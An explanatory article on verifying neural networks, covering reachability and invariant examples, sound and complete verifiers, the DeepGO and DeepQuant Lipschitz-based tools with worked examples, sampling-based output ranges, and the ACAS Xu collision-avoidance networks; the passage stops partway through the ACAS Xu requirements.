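# Reachability examples and invariant examples: two safety risks of neural networks

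## What reachability examples and invariant examples are

Reachability examples and invariant examples are two kinds of input on which a neural network fails. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another, using parameters fitted to data. A reachability example is an input that makes the network produce an output that a written requirement doesn't permit. An invariant example is a changed input for which the network gives the same answer as before, even though the correct answer is now different.

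Formal verification, the branch of computer science that mathematically proves properties of programs and machines, has long studied reachability. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) described invariant examples in image classifiers. *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Ruan and Huang, 2020) then put reachability examples and invariant examples into one scheme of safety risks.

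### Input regions and safe sets

A network with n inputs and m outputs is a function f that takes n numbers to m numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels gives 784 inputs, and a classifier of handwritten digits has ten outputs, one score per digit. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes how each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A classifier's label is the index of its largest output, so the label is 7 if the score for "7" is the highest.

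A tester runs the network on some inputs and looks at the results, and however many inputs the tester picks, nearly all the others remain untried. Verification deals with a whole region of inputs at once. Call the region X and the set of permitted outputs, the safe set, S. The specification is then the statement

for all x in X, f(x) lies in S.

Liu and colleagues build their survey of the field on this form. The reachable set is the set of outputs that the network can produce from X, and the specification holds exactly when this set lies inside S. In the broad sense, a reachability example is an input x in X for which f(x) falls outside S. Verification researchers usually call such an input a counterexample.

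For a controller, X might be a range for each sensor reading. For an image classifier, X is usually a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance d of some reference input x0. The shape of the ball depends on how distance is measured. Under the maximum norm, distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the ball is a box in which every pixel value can change by up to d. Other norms use the sum of the changes over all pixels or the straight-line distance.

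Suppose X is the norm ball around a picture, and S contains the outputs in which the picture's label scores higher than every other label. The specification then requires that no small change to the picture alter the network's label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call an input that violates this specification a sensitivity adversarial example, assuming that such a small change leaves the correct label the same. The best-known fault of image classifiers is therefore a reachability example in the broad sense, for this particular safe set.

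### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to work by hand can show both faults:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), with x1 and x2 each between 0 and 1.

When x1 is the larger input, the right-hand ReLU gives zero and y equals x1 − x2. When x2 is larger, y equals x2 − x1. So the output is the absolute difference between the inputs, and the reachable set is every number from 0 to 1.

Suppose the specification permits outputs up to 0.8. The input (1, 0.1) gives ReLU(0.9) + ReLU(−0.9) = 0.9 + 0 = 0.9, which exceeds the limit, so (1, 0.1) is a reachability example. Anyone can confirm the violation by running the network once on this input.

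A search that finds no violating input settles much less than one that does. The violating inputs fill two triangles in opposite corners of the unit square, which together cover 4 per cent of its area. A tester who draws 100 inputs at random will miss both triangles about once in 60 attempts. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.99 shrinks the triangles to a ten-thousandth of the square, and the same tester will then miss both 99 times in 100, even though the specification is still false.

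Verification programs start from a description of the violation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains the convention for an annual contest between such programs. Each instance consists of a network, a time limit, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the two conditions together define a counterexample. For the toy network, they would be "x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1" and "y is greater than 0.8". A program refutes the specification by finding an input for which both conditions hold, or proves it by showing that no such input exists.

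### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification or find a counterexample to it. It is sound if it never declares a false specification proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer.

Many fast verifiers are sound but not complete. Interval arithmetic, which *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses as its example of an incomplete method, shows why. If the limit for the toy network is 1.2, the specification is true. Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The differences x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 both range from −1 to 1, so each ReLU's output is bounded between 0 and 1, and their sum between 0 and 2. This bound is loose because it ignores that the two ReLUs are never positive together. The range from 0 to 2 still contains the true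 reachable set, so any proof based on it is valid. But 2 exceeds 1.2, so the verifier can't prove the specification and should return "unknown".

Splitting the problem into two cases shows that y stays within the limit of 1.2. If x1 is at least x2, then y = x1 − x2, which cannot exceed 1. Otherwise, y = x2 − x1, which cannot exceed 1 either. Together, the two cases cover the whole square.

The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with network size. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a network with n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, one for each combination of units that are switched on or off. They also prove that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

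A verifier can also bound each ReLU's output with a straight line, which can avoid splitting the proof into cases. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) combines these bounds with splitting. For a ReLU whose incoming value s runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the output is at most u(s − l)/(u − l). In the toy network, l is −1 and u is 1. Writing s for x1 − x2, the two ReLUs give at most (s + 1)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The s cancels in the sum, so y is at most 1, and the proof needs no cases. The bound is exact here because the network is symmetrical. On larger networks it is usually too high, and the verifier has to split.

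Authors define soundness and completeness slightly differently. If a verifier reports a violation where there is none, Liu and colleagues count that as a failure of completeness, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems* counts it as a failure of soundness. Under both definitions, a verifier that certifies a false specification is unsound, and a single counterexample proves this. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes the case where only one verifier reports a proof and no other program can refute it, which leaves no easy way to test whether the claim is right.

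Soundness also depends on the arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes a "theoretical" network, a function with exact real parameters, from the network that runs on a computer. Because computers round their results, a proof about exact numbers may not cover the deployed program. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a new version of the standard language for writing specifications, requires each specification to declare the type of number it uses. The earlier version had no way to do this.

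### Correct answers and the oracle

Unlike the check so far, the definition of an invariant example requires an oracle, O, which assigns each input its correct answer. For pictures, the oracle is usually human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues add a "garbage class" for inputs that have no sensible label, such as a grey smear that nobody would read as a digit.

Jacobsen and colleagues call an input x\* an invariance-based adversarial example of x if the network treats x\* and x alike but O(x\*) differs from O(x). "Alike" can mean that the two inputs get the same label, the same output scores, or the same values in some inner layer. Tramèr and colleagues use a narrower definition, which compares only the labels and requires x\* to lie within a set distance of x.

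Now suppose the toy network is used in a device that reports which of its two inputs is larger. The pairs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.2) both give y = 0.5, but the correct answers are "the second" and "the first", respectively. Any rule that turns y into an answer must give the same answer for both pairs, so it is wrong about at least one of them. If it is right about (0.2, 0.7), then (0.7, 0.2) is an invariant example. The same problem occurs throughout the square wherever the two inputs differ, because swapping them changes the correct answer but not y.

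The same network would not have this fault if its task were to report how far apart the inputs are, because 0.5 would then be correct both times. The parameters, inputs and outputs are identical for both tasks, and only the oracle differs.

Jacobsen and colleagues also noticed that, without a limit on distance, one input can be both a sensitivity example and an invariant example. For instance, a network might label a picture as an 8 when people read it as a 3. The picture is a sensitivity example relative to another 3 that the network labels correctly, because the network's answer changed though the digit did not. It is also an invariant example relative to a correctly labelled 8, because the answer stayed the same though the digit changed. Definitions of both faults therefore name a reference input x as well as the faulty one. Tramèr and colleagues also restrict the distance between them,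 because otherwise any misread digit in a test set would qualify as an invariant example of some other digit.

### The table of 2020

Xu, Ruan and Huang assume that a network trained on human labels is meant to reproduce human decisions, so they treat a mismatch between the two as a safety risk. The network's decision is its top label only if that label's probability exceeds the others by a set threshold. Otherwise the decision is 0, meaning "unsure". A human decision is also 0 when the person cannot decide.

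They then take an input x to which the network and a person give the same definite label, change it slightly, and compare what the network and the person decide on the changed input. Each can keep the old label, switch to another or abstain, which makes nine combinations.

| | Network keeps its label | Network gives another label | Network is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person keeps the label** | no obvious error | adversarial example | uncertainty example |
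| **Person gives another label** | invariant example | no obvious error | uncertainty example |
| **Person cannot decide** | adversarial example | adversarial example | no obvious error |

They added the uncertainty example themselves. They illustrate it with a car whose driver shares control with a neural network. The network is unsure and tries to hand back control, but the driver finds the scene clear, trusts the system to handle it, and has stopped paying attention. Their definition of adversarial examples is also broader than usual, since it includes inputs on which the network is confident and a person cannot decide.

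The centre cell, "no obvious error", can include cases where the network is wrong. If a person now reads the altered picture as a 5 and the network labels it 8, the pair falls in this cell because both have moved away from the old label. The table only records whether each decision changed, so it can miss disagreements between the two new labels.

Reachability examples do not appear in the table. Xu, Ruan and Huang define them separately, through the probabilities that the network assigns to labels. Write f_j(x) for the probability of label j on input x, and fix a margin ε. A slightly changed input x′ is a reachability example if

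f_j(x′) ≥ f_j(x) + ε.

The idea is that a person may expect small changes to the input to leave a probability roughly the same. Suppose a network gives a picture of a 3 a 0.10 probability of being an 8, and the margin is 0.30. If a small change to the picture raises that probability to 0.45, the changed picture is a reachability example, even if the network still labels it a 3 with probability 0.50.

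This narrow definition is a special case of the general check. The region X is the norm ball around x, and the safe set S contains every output whose j-th entry is less than f_j(x) + ε. Since x is fixed, f_j(x) + ε is a constant (0.40 in the example). The general check also allows other choices of S, such as one that limits a steering angle or forbids a particular piece of advice to a pilot.

Xu, Ruan and Huang are not quite consistent about ε. In their definition of reachability, ε is the permitted rise in a probability, but in their measure of it, f_j(x) − ε, ε is a fixed threshold for the probability itself. They also treat negative values of such expressions as risky. Taken literally, this would flag a probability that is too low, whereas their definition flags one that has risen too high. Comparing the paper's numbers with its definitions therefore requires checking which version applies.

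The paper's measuring tool, DeepQuant, estimates how far an input can move before a risk appears. It covers adversarial, uncertainty and reachability examples. It leaves out invariant examples because every safety property in the paper is an expression in the network's outputs, which don't include the human decision O(x).

### Three meanings of "invariant"

The word "invariant" has three meanings in this literature, and two of them describe something good.

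When it names a fault, "invariance" refers to an answer that stays the same when it should change. Xu, Ruan and Huang took this usage from *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which treats it as the complement of a more familiar fault, in which a network is too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to its task.

"Invariant" can also describe a desirable property, that a label stays the same under noise. Xu, Ruan and Huang use the word this way too, in the introduction to the same paper. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) avoids this confusion by applying the word to the oracle, which gives the correct label. For a given image, the "oracle-invariant" set contains all images within the allowed distance that have the same correct label, and the "oracle-sensitive" set contains those with a different one. A good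 classifier keeps its label throughout the oracle-invariant set and changes it on the oracle-sensitive set. An invariant example is then an oracle-sensitive image on which the classifier's label does not change.

In control engineering, a set of states is invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. The idea belongs to what Kaulen and colleagues call closed-loop verification, which examines how a network steers a system over time, whereas open-loop verification examines the network's outputs on their own. A set is control-invariant if some controller can keep a system that starts inside it there forever. If a network chooses an action that takes the system out of such a set, the fault is a reachability example, not an invariant example, despite the set's name.

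### Why one check needs only a written set

To look for reachability examples, a verifier needs the network, the region X and the safe set S. All three exist as files before the search begins, and nobody has to judge individual inputs during it. Engineers use their judgement earlier, when they decide what S should contain. If they choose S badly, a proof about it is still valid but doesn't establish the property they wanted.

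A safe set S alone is not enough to identify an invariant example. The two inputs have the same output, so S either contains that output or excludes it. For (0.2, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.2), no limit on y can separate the good answer from the bad one. Identifying the example also requires knowing the correct answer for each input.

Sometimes that information fits into a formula, as "which input is larger" does. A verifier could then search directly for two points (a, b) and (c, d) in the unit square, with a greater than b and c less than d, on which the network's outputs are equal. The points (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) are a solution. VNN-LIB 2.0 (Roy and colleagues) can express this search because it allows several applications of one network in a single specification. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output. Users got round the limit by merging copies of the network into one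 larger file, so the file they verified was not the file they deployed.

Nobody has a formula for "looks like a 3". Distance from x is an unreliable substitute, because a nearby input can have a different correct answer and a distant input can have the same one. In the toy task, (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by only 0.02 in each coordinate, yet their correct answers are opposite. The point (1, 0) differs from (0.51, 0.49) by 0.49 in each coordinate but has the same correct answer.

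A better measure of distance might help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Anyone who had such a distance could collect one labelled example of each class and classify every new input correctly by giving it the label of its nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues automated part of the search for invariant examples on handwritten digits, but found that a procedure with a person in the loop worked better.

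## Confidence ranges of digit classifiers: DeepGO and DeepQuant

Someone testing a handwritten-digit classifier may want to know how low the probability of the right digit can fall when some of the pixels change. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) presented DeepGO, a program that computes the lowest and highest values an output can take over a region of inputs. Both DeepGO and DeepQuant, Xu, Ruan and Huang's measuring tool, use a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function's value can change per unit of change in its input.

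### The sawtooth bound

Let w(x) be the output of interest, such as the network's confidence in the label "0", meaning the probability it gives to that label. Suppose for now that only one input x varies, between a and b. If K is a Lipschitz constant for w, then

|w(x) − w(y)| ≤ K |x − y| for all x and y between a and b.

A single run of the network at a point y therefore limits w everywhere else, because w can fall by at most K for each unit of distance from y:

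w(x) ≥ w(y) − K |x − y|.

The graph of the right-hand side peaks at y and slopes down in a straight line on each side. Each further run of the network adds another peak, and the best lower bound at any x is the highest of these lines at x. The combined bound looks like the edge of a saw. The true curve never falls below it and touches it at the points where the network has run.

The lowest point of the saw is a lower bound on the minimum of w. The lowest value that the network has actually produced is an upper bound on the same minimum. DeepGO next runs the network at the bottom of the deepest tooth, since w could be lowest there. Between two neighbouring points y1 and y2, the bottom of the tooth is at

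x = (y1 + y2)/2 − (w(y2) − w(y1))/(2K),

and its height is (w(y1) + w(y2))/2 − K(y2 − y1)/2. The search stops when the upper and lower bounds differ by no more than a chosen tolerance ε. To find the maximum of w, DeepGO minimises −w in the same way.

For example, let x range from 0 to 1, with K = 2, w(0) = 0.9 and w(1) = 0.7. The line from the left is 0.9 − 2x and the line from the right is 0.7 − 2(1 − x). They meet at x = 0.55, at a height of −0.2. The lowest value computed so far is 0.7, so the minimum lies between −0.2 and 0.7. The lower bound isn't useful yet, because a probability can't be negative.

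Suppose the next run gives w(0.55) = 0.6. Two shallower teeth replace the old one, with bottoms at x = 0.35 and x = 0.75, both at a height of 0.2. The minimum now lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the gap has shrunk from 0.9 to 0.4.

The two new bottoms always have the same height, halfway between the old bottom and the new value, here (−0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.2. Each run therefore raises the tooth it splits by more than ε/2, as long as the gap exceeds ε. Ruan and colleagues use this to show that the search ends in a time proportional to the length of the interval.

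### Several inputs at once

When several inputs vary, DeepGO nests its searches, one level for each input, so eight inputs take eight levels. With two inputs, it defines φ(x1) as the minimum of w over x2 while x1 stays fixed. The outer search minimizes φ(x1) over x1, and computing each value of φ requires an inner search over x2.

The search does not use the network's internal structure, so the number of neurons affects only how long each run takes. The method also works with networks other than ReLU networks. Ruan and colleagues prove that layers with several other common functions, including the softmax that turns scores into probabilities, have Lipschitz constants too.

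The number of varying inputs matters far more. If w is flat, with K = 2 and ε = 0.05, a search over one input takes 33 runs. Plain nesting would take 33² = 1,089 runs for two inputs and about 1.4 trillion for eight. DeepGO tries to save work by keeping all unfinished inner searches open and continuing whichever looks most promising.

Errors also accumulate across the nested searches. Each search finds its minimum only to within a tolerance, and the total error is at most the sum of these tolerances.

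### Eight pixels of a handwritten digit

Ruan and colleagues trained seven networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after shrinking the pictures to 14 by 14 pixels. The networks had between 5 and 19 layers and labelled 95 to 99 per cent of the test pictures correctly. The team picked 20 pictures, two for each digit, and four groups of eight pixels. In each analysis, the eight pixels in one group could each take any value from black to white while the other 188 pixels stayed fixed.

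For one picture of a 0, the shallowest network's confidence was 99.95 per cent. According to DeepGO, changing one group of eight pixels could only move this confidence between 74.36 and 99.98 per cent. The probabilities of the ten digits add up to 100 per cent, so if this range is correct, no other digit can get more than 25.64 per cent, and no setting of these pixels changes the network's label.

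The tolerance was 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Lowering the bottom of the range by that much leaves 69.36 per cent, which is still more than half, so the conclusion stands. This assumes that 0.05 is the tolerance for the final range, as the paper defines it. If each of the eight nested searches had its own tolerance of 0.05, the errors could add up to 40 points and the conclusion would no longer follow.

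For a picture of a 9 and a different group of pixels, the deepest network's confidence in "9" ranged from 1.8 to 100 per cent. The lowest value comes from an actual picture, which the network labels as an 8. Running the network once on this picture confirms the result, whatever the value of K. The picture is a reachability example for any specification that requires, say, at least 50 per cent confidence in "9". It is also a sensitivity adversarial example if people still read it as a 9.

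These two results come from different pictures and pixels, so they don't show which network is more robust. Comparing networks on the same 9 and the same pixels is fairer, and in that test one of the other networks had a range of 94.2 to 100 per cent. None of the seven networks kept its label on every picture and every group of pixels.

A narrow range is desirable only if every picture in the region still shows the same digit. If some setting of the eight pixels turned the 0 into a different digit, the proof that the network's label never changes would also prove that the network misclassifies that picture, which would make it an invariant example. DeepGO has no human labels for the altered pictures, so it can't detect such cases.

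### Why the constant matters

The lower limit of 74.36 per cent is proven only if K is large enough. If K is smaller than the true rate of change, the sawtooth bound can rise above the true curve, and the search can stop before it finds the minimum.

One safe way to get K is to multiply a limit for each layer. For a layer's weights, the limit is the largest factor by which they can stretch an input. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, describe this product as highly conservative. It is too large even for the two-input network from the previous section, which outputs |x1 − x2|. The network's true constant for straight-line distance is √2, or about 1.41. Its first-layer weights can stretch an input by a factor of 2 and its second-layer weights by √2, so the product is about 2.83, twice the true value. A larger K makes the teeth deeper, so the search needs more runs.

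Ruan and colleagues therefore propose estimating K during the search as the steepest slope found so far between neighbouring points, multiplied by a factor η greater than 1. They argue that this is harmless because, with enough points, the steepest observed slope approaches the true maximum. But a real search evaluates only a limited number of points, and the estimate influences which ones.

As an example of what can go wrong, suppose w falls in a straight line from 0.9 at x = 0 to 0.7 at x = 1, except for a narrow dip to 0.6 at x = 0.55. The true K is 2, and we set η = 2 and ε = 0.05.

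1. The first two runs give w(0) = 0.9 and w(1) = 0.7. The slope between them is 0.2, so the estimate of K is 0.4.
2. With K = 0.4, the bottom of the tooth is at x = 0.75, at a height of 0.6. The network runs there and returns 0.75, which is on the straight line.
3. All observed slopes are still 0.2, so K stays at 0.4. The new teeth reach down to 0.675. The lowest value seen is 0.7, the gap is 0.025, and the search stops.

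The program reports that w never falls below 0.675, but w(0.55) is 0.6. With the true K of 2, the same three values would allow a minimum as low as 0.075, and the search would have continued.

Increasing η would help in this example, but no fixed η works for all functions. *On using estimates of Lipschitz constants in global optimization* (Hansen, Jaumard and Lu, 1992) describes functions of one variable for which this kind of estimate misses the best value, however large the multiple. A range that DeepGO computes with an estimated K is therefore evidence that the network is safe, but not a proof.

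### DeepQuant's safe radius

In *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, the user of DeepQuant writes a safety expression s(x), a formula in the network's outputs that is negative when there is a risk. To check whether label b can overtake label a, the expression is

s(x) = f_a(x) − f_b(x) − ε,

where f_a(x) is the probability of label a and ε is now a required margin. If a picture gets 0.70 for "3" and 0.30 for "8", and the margin is zero, s is 0.4. For uncertainty examples, the expression measures how far the probabilities are from being equal.

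DeepQuant then looks for the fastest change in s, measured from the reference input x:

Q = the maximum of |s(x′) − s(x)| / ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ within distance d of x.

By the safe-radius theorem, no input within a distance s(x)/Q of x has a risk, provided that this distance is at most d. This is because s falls by at most Qr over a distance r from x, so it is at least s(x) − Qr, which is not negative when r is at most s(x)/Q. With s(x) = 0.4 and Q = 2, the safe radius is 0.2.

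The theorem is correct for the expression s, but s compares only two of the ten labels. Within the radius of 0.2, the network can't rank "8" above "3", but it might still rank "5" above "3". To prove that the label stays constant, a tester would have to repeat the calculation for all nine other labels and take the smallest radius. DeepGO's general test avoids this by comparing the original label with all the others at once.

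The larger problem is finding Q. DeepQuant uses mesh adaptive direct search, which needs only the network's outputs and no gradients. It tests points on a grid around the best input found so far. If none is better, it tests nearby points in several directions. When it finds an improvement, it moves to that point and keeps or widens the grid spacing. Otherwise it makes the grid finer and tries again. A graphics processor can evaluate many of these points at once, which made the search about 25 times faster in a test on 1,000 pictures.

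In theory, this method converges to a local stationary point, where small moves bring no further improvement, so it may miss a steeper change elsewhere in the region. Every ratio the search finds comes from a real input, so the estimate of Q can be too low but never too high (apart from rounding). Since Q is in the denominator, underestimating it makes the claimed safe radius too large.

With s = 0.4 and a true Q of 2, the radius is 0.2. If the search finds a Q of only 1.6, the reported radius is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. If s falls at the full rate of 2 in some direction, it reaches zero at a distance of 0.2 and −0.06 at 0.23. The input at 0.23 has the risk that the program was meant to rule out, yet it lies inside the supposedly safe ball. The search gives a lower bound on Q, but the radius estimate would need an upper bound to be conservative, as Xu, Ruan and Huang call it.

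Their own experiments show how easily a search can miss the steepest change. On ten MNIST pictures, they compared DeepQuant with a million random samples from the allowed region. DeepQuant found steeper changes with far fewer runs of the network, so the random samples missed the steepest change, and DeepQuant may have missed it too.

DeepGO provided a better reference value only for a small network with five inputs, because it was too slow on the MNIST pictures. On the small network, DeepQuant came close to DeepGO's answer with about 2,000 runs of the network, compared with about 13,000 for DeepGO, which is encouraging for small problems.

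DeepQuant's expression for reachability, f_l(x) − ε, also needs a correction, because it flags a fall in probability and not the rise in the paper's definition. An expression that fits the definition would be

s(x′) = f_l(x) + ε − f_l(x′),

where x is the fixed reference input. At x itself, this equals ε, so the safe radius is ε/Q. With a margin of 0.30 and Q = 2, it would be 0.15. DeepQuant's method could handle this expression without other changes, though it still couldn't measure invariant examples.

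### Running times

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with two programs that can only handle ReLU networks, using test networks with two inputs and one output. The first program was Reluplex, the verifier by Katz and colleagues. The second was SHERLOCK, from *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which alternates between a local search that follows gradients and a global search that solves an optimisation problem with whole-number variables.

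| Layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO ran on a notebook computer with 16 GB of memory. The times for SHERLOCK and Reluplex come from the SHERLOCK paper, whose tests ran on a workstation with 23 processor cores and 63 GB of memory, so the hardware favoured the two older programs. However, Ruan and colleagues trained their own networks on the SHERLOCK paper's data, so the programs didn't all analyse the same networks. The networks also had only two inputs, which suits DeepGO.

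Xu, Ruan and Huang repeated the comparison with DeepQuant, again running their own tools on the notebook and the others on the workstation. DeepQuant took 1.6 seconds on average for six ReLU networks. They report that it was 108 times faster than SHERLOCK and 300 times faster than Reluplex, excluding the cases where Reluplex timed out. On a network with five inputs, it was nearly 20 times faster than DeepGO, whose running time grew almost exponentially with the number of inputs.

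These speeds are hard to compare because Reluplex can prove that no input in the region violates a specification, while DeepQuant returns the most extreme input it has found. Each program was timed until its error was within 0.01, but calculating the error of a search like DeepQuant's requires knowing the correct answer from another source.

### Recurrent networks and DeepAgn

*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) extends DeepGO's method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information from one step to the next. For a sequence of fixed length, a recurrent network is equivalent to an ordinary network with a layer for each step, and the paper uses this to prove that recurrent networks also have Lipschitz constants. Its program, DeepAgn, finds the range of each label's confidence and then uses a binary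 search to find the largest radius at which the label stays the same.

DeepAgn estimates K from observed slopes by the same rule as DeepGO. When Zhang and colleagues tested fixed values instead, K = 0.1 gave a false safe radius. Values of 1 or more gave the correct radius in that test, but larger values took longer. The running time also grew exponentially with the number of pixels that could change.

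They also compared DeepAgn with POPQORN, a program that computes a safe radius for recurrent networks by bounding each nonlinear function from above and below. On one type of MNIST network, POPQORN's average radius was 0.0198 and DeepAgn's was 0.5227. An attack program found pictures that changed the label at an average distance of 0.8427. Methods like POPQORN's give a lower bound on the true safe radius, often one that is much too small, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. DeepAgn's average lies between the two. It may well be closer to the true value than POPQORN's, but it is guaranteed to be safe only if K was large enough.

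An audio test in the same paper shows why such results need checking. DeepAgn varied seven values in a one-second recording of a spoken word. The paper describes the network as safe for changes of up to 0.2 in one place, but gives the exact maximum safe radius as 0.1591 in another. If both figures refer to the same recording, at least one is wrong.

### Proven bounds on the Lipschitz constant

A proven upper limit on the network's rate of change would remove the weakness of DeepGO and DeepQuant. Computing the smallest such limit, the Lipschitz constant, is NP-hard. Taking the gradient at many points doesn't give a proven limit, because the steepest point may lie between them.

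Xu and Sivaranjani compute a strict upper bound for a small region around an input. Their method uses the fact that a ReLU's slope is 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on. Each unit can be in either state over the whole input space, but many units never switch within a small region, so their slopes there are known exactly. In the two-input network, for instance, x1 is larger than x2 everywhere near the point (0.9, 0.1), so the first ReLU is on, the second is off, and the output is x1 − x2. The constant is then exactly √2, which the product overestimates as 2.83.

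Their program goes through the network one layer at a time. It works out the possible slopes of each unit in the region and passes them to the next layer. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of layers. Earlier methods solved one large problem for the whole network, and the computation quickly became impractical for deep networks. In tests on very small regions, the bound came close to the exact rate of change at the centre.

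A proven constant L also gives a range for the outputs. If inputs stay within δ of a central input, outputs stay within Lδ of the output at that centre. With a score of 5 at the centre, L = 10 and δ = 0.1, the score stays between 4 and 6. The range includes every value the network can produce for these inputs, and may include some it never produces.

The same kind of bound would fix DeepQuant's theorem. Suppose s = 0.4, the true Q is 2 and the proven upper bound on Q is 2.5. The radius is then 0.4/2.5 = 0.16, which is smaller than the true safe radius of 0.2, but no input within it is risky.

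### Output ranges from random samples

For large networks, even these methods may take too long. Some researchers instead draw random inputs and use statistics to estimate how much of the network's behaviour the sample covers. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes a simple version of this approach, called conformal inference. The program runs the network on a set of inputs and takes the average output as a centre. It then draws a separate calibration set and scores each input by how far its output lies from the centre. It sorts the scores and picks one near the top as a threshold. The reported range is a box that contains every output with a score up to this threshold.

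Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, applied a more elaborate form of the method to TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in pictures. They trained a simpler model to imitate the network and used the calibration set to bound the difference between the two. With 9,230 samples per specification, they obtained 99.9 per cent coverage with 99.9 per cent confidence. All three specifications they tested passed, in 111 to 132 seconds each.

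Coverage is the probability that a new random input gives an output inside the reported set. The calibration set is random too, so repeating the procedure with fresh samples gives a different coverage each time, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains. The basic conformal guarantee ensures the desired coverage only on average, so a confidence level is needed to limit how often a single run falls short.

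The number 9,230 fits a threshold at the second-highest score. Suppose that a candidate set leaves out 0.1 per cent of inputs. The chance that at most one of 9,230 random inputs falls outside it is

0.999⁹²³⁰ + 9,230 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹²²⁹ ≈ 0.001.

The procedure produces a set with less than 99.9 per cent coverage at most about once in 1,000 runs. With 9,229 samples, this probability would be slightly above 0.001.

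Tumlin and colleagues state that the set may omit the outputs of some inputs. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that the omitted outputs can be far from the reported set. A network may produce a separate cluster of outputs for a few rare inputs, and the set can miss the whole cluster while still meeting its coverage target.

The two-input network shows how a false specification can pass. One input in 10,000 breaks the limit of 0.99 on its output. If a program draws 9,230 random inputs and uses the second-highest output as its upper bound, then in about 76 per cent of runs at most one of those inputs breaks the limit. The upper bound is then no higher than 0.99, and the program reports that the specification holds. The statistical guarantee is still correct, because the range covers more than 99.9 per cent of random inputs. But the input (1, 0) gives an output of 1,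 so anyone who deliberately chooses it will break the limit every time.

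## ACAS Xu: collision-avoidance networks that give forbidden advice

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of the drone and a nearby aircraft, the intruder, to advise whether the drone should turn. An early version stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft electronics, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB.

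A table covers a finite number of situations, but a network also gives advice for every situation in between. Engineers had tested earlier systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests can't rule out faults between the tested points. They tried their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype set of 45 networks that other researchers have since used as a benchmark.

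### Five measurements and five scores

Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder, in feet
- the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's heading
- the drone's speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Angles are in radians and run counterclockwise, so a positive direction means the intruder is on the left. Two more quantities determine which network the system uses: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each combination has its own network, for a total of 45.

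Every network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs. Each output is the score of one advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas an image classifier picks the class with the highest.

### Ten requirements

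Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Three of them show the different forms a safe set can take.

Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more.

Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the intruder is ahead of the drone and flying almost directly towards it. The property applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead, and at a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians. It also applies only when the drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960.

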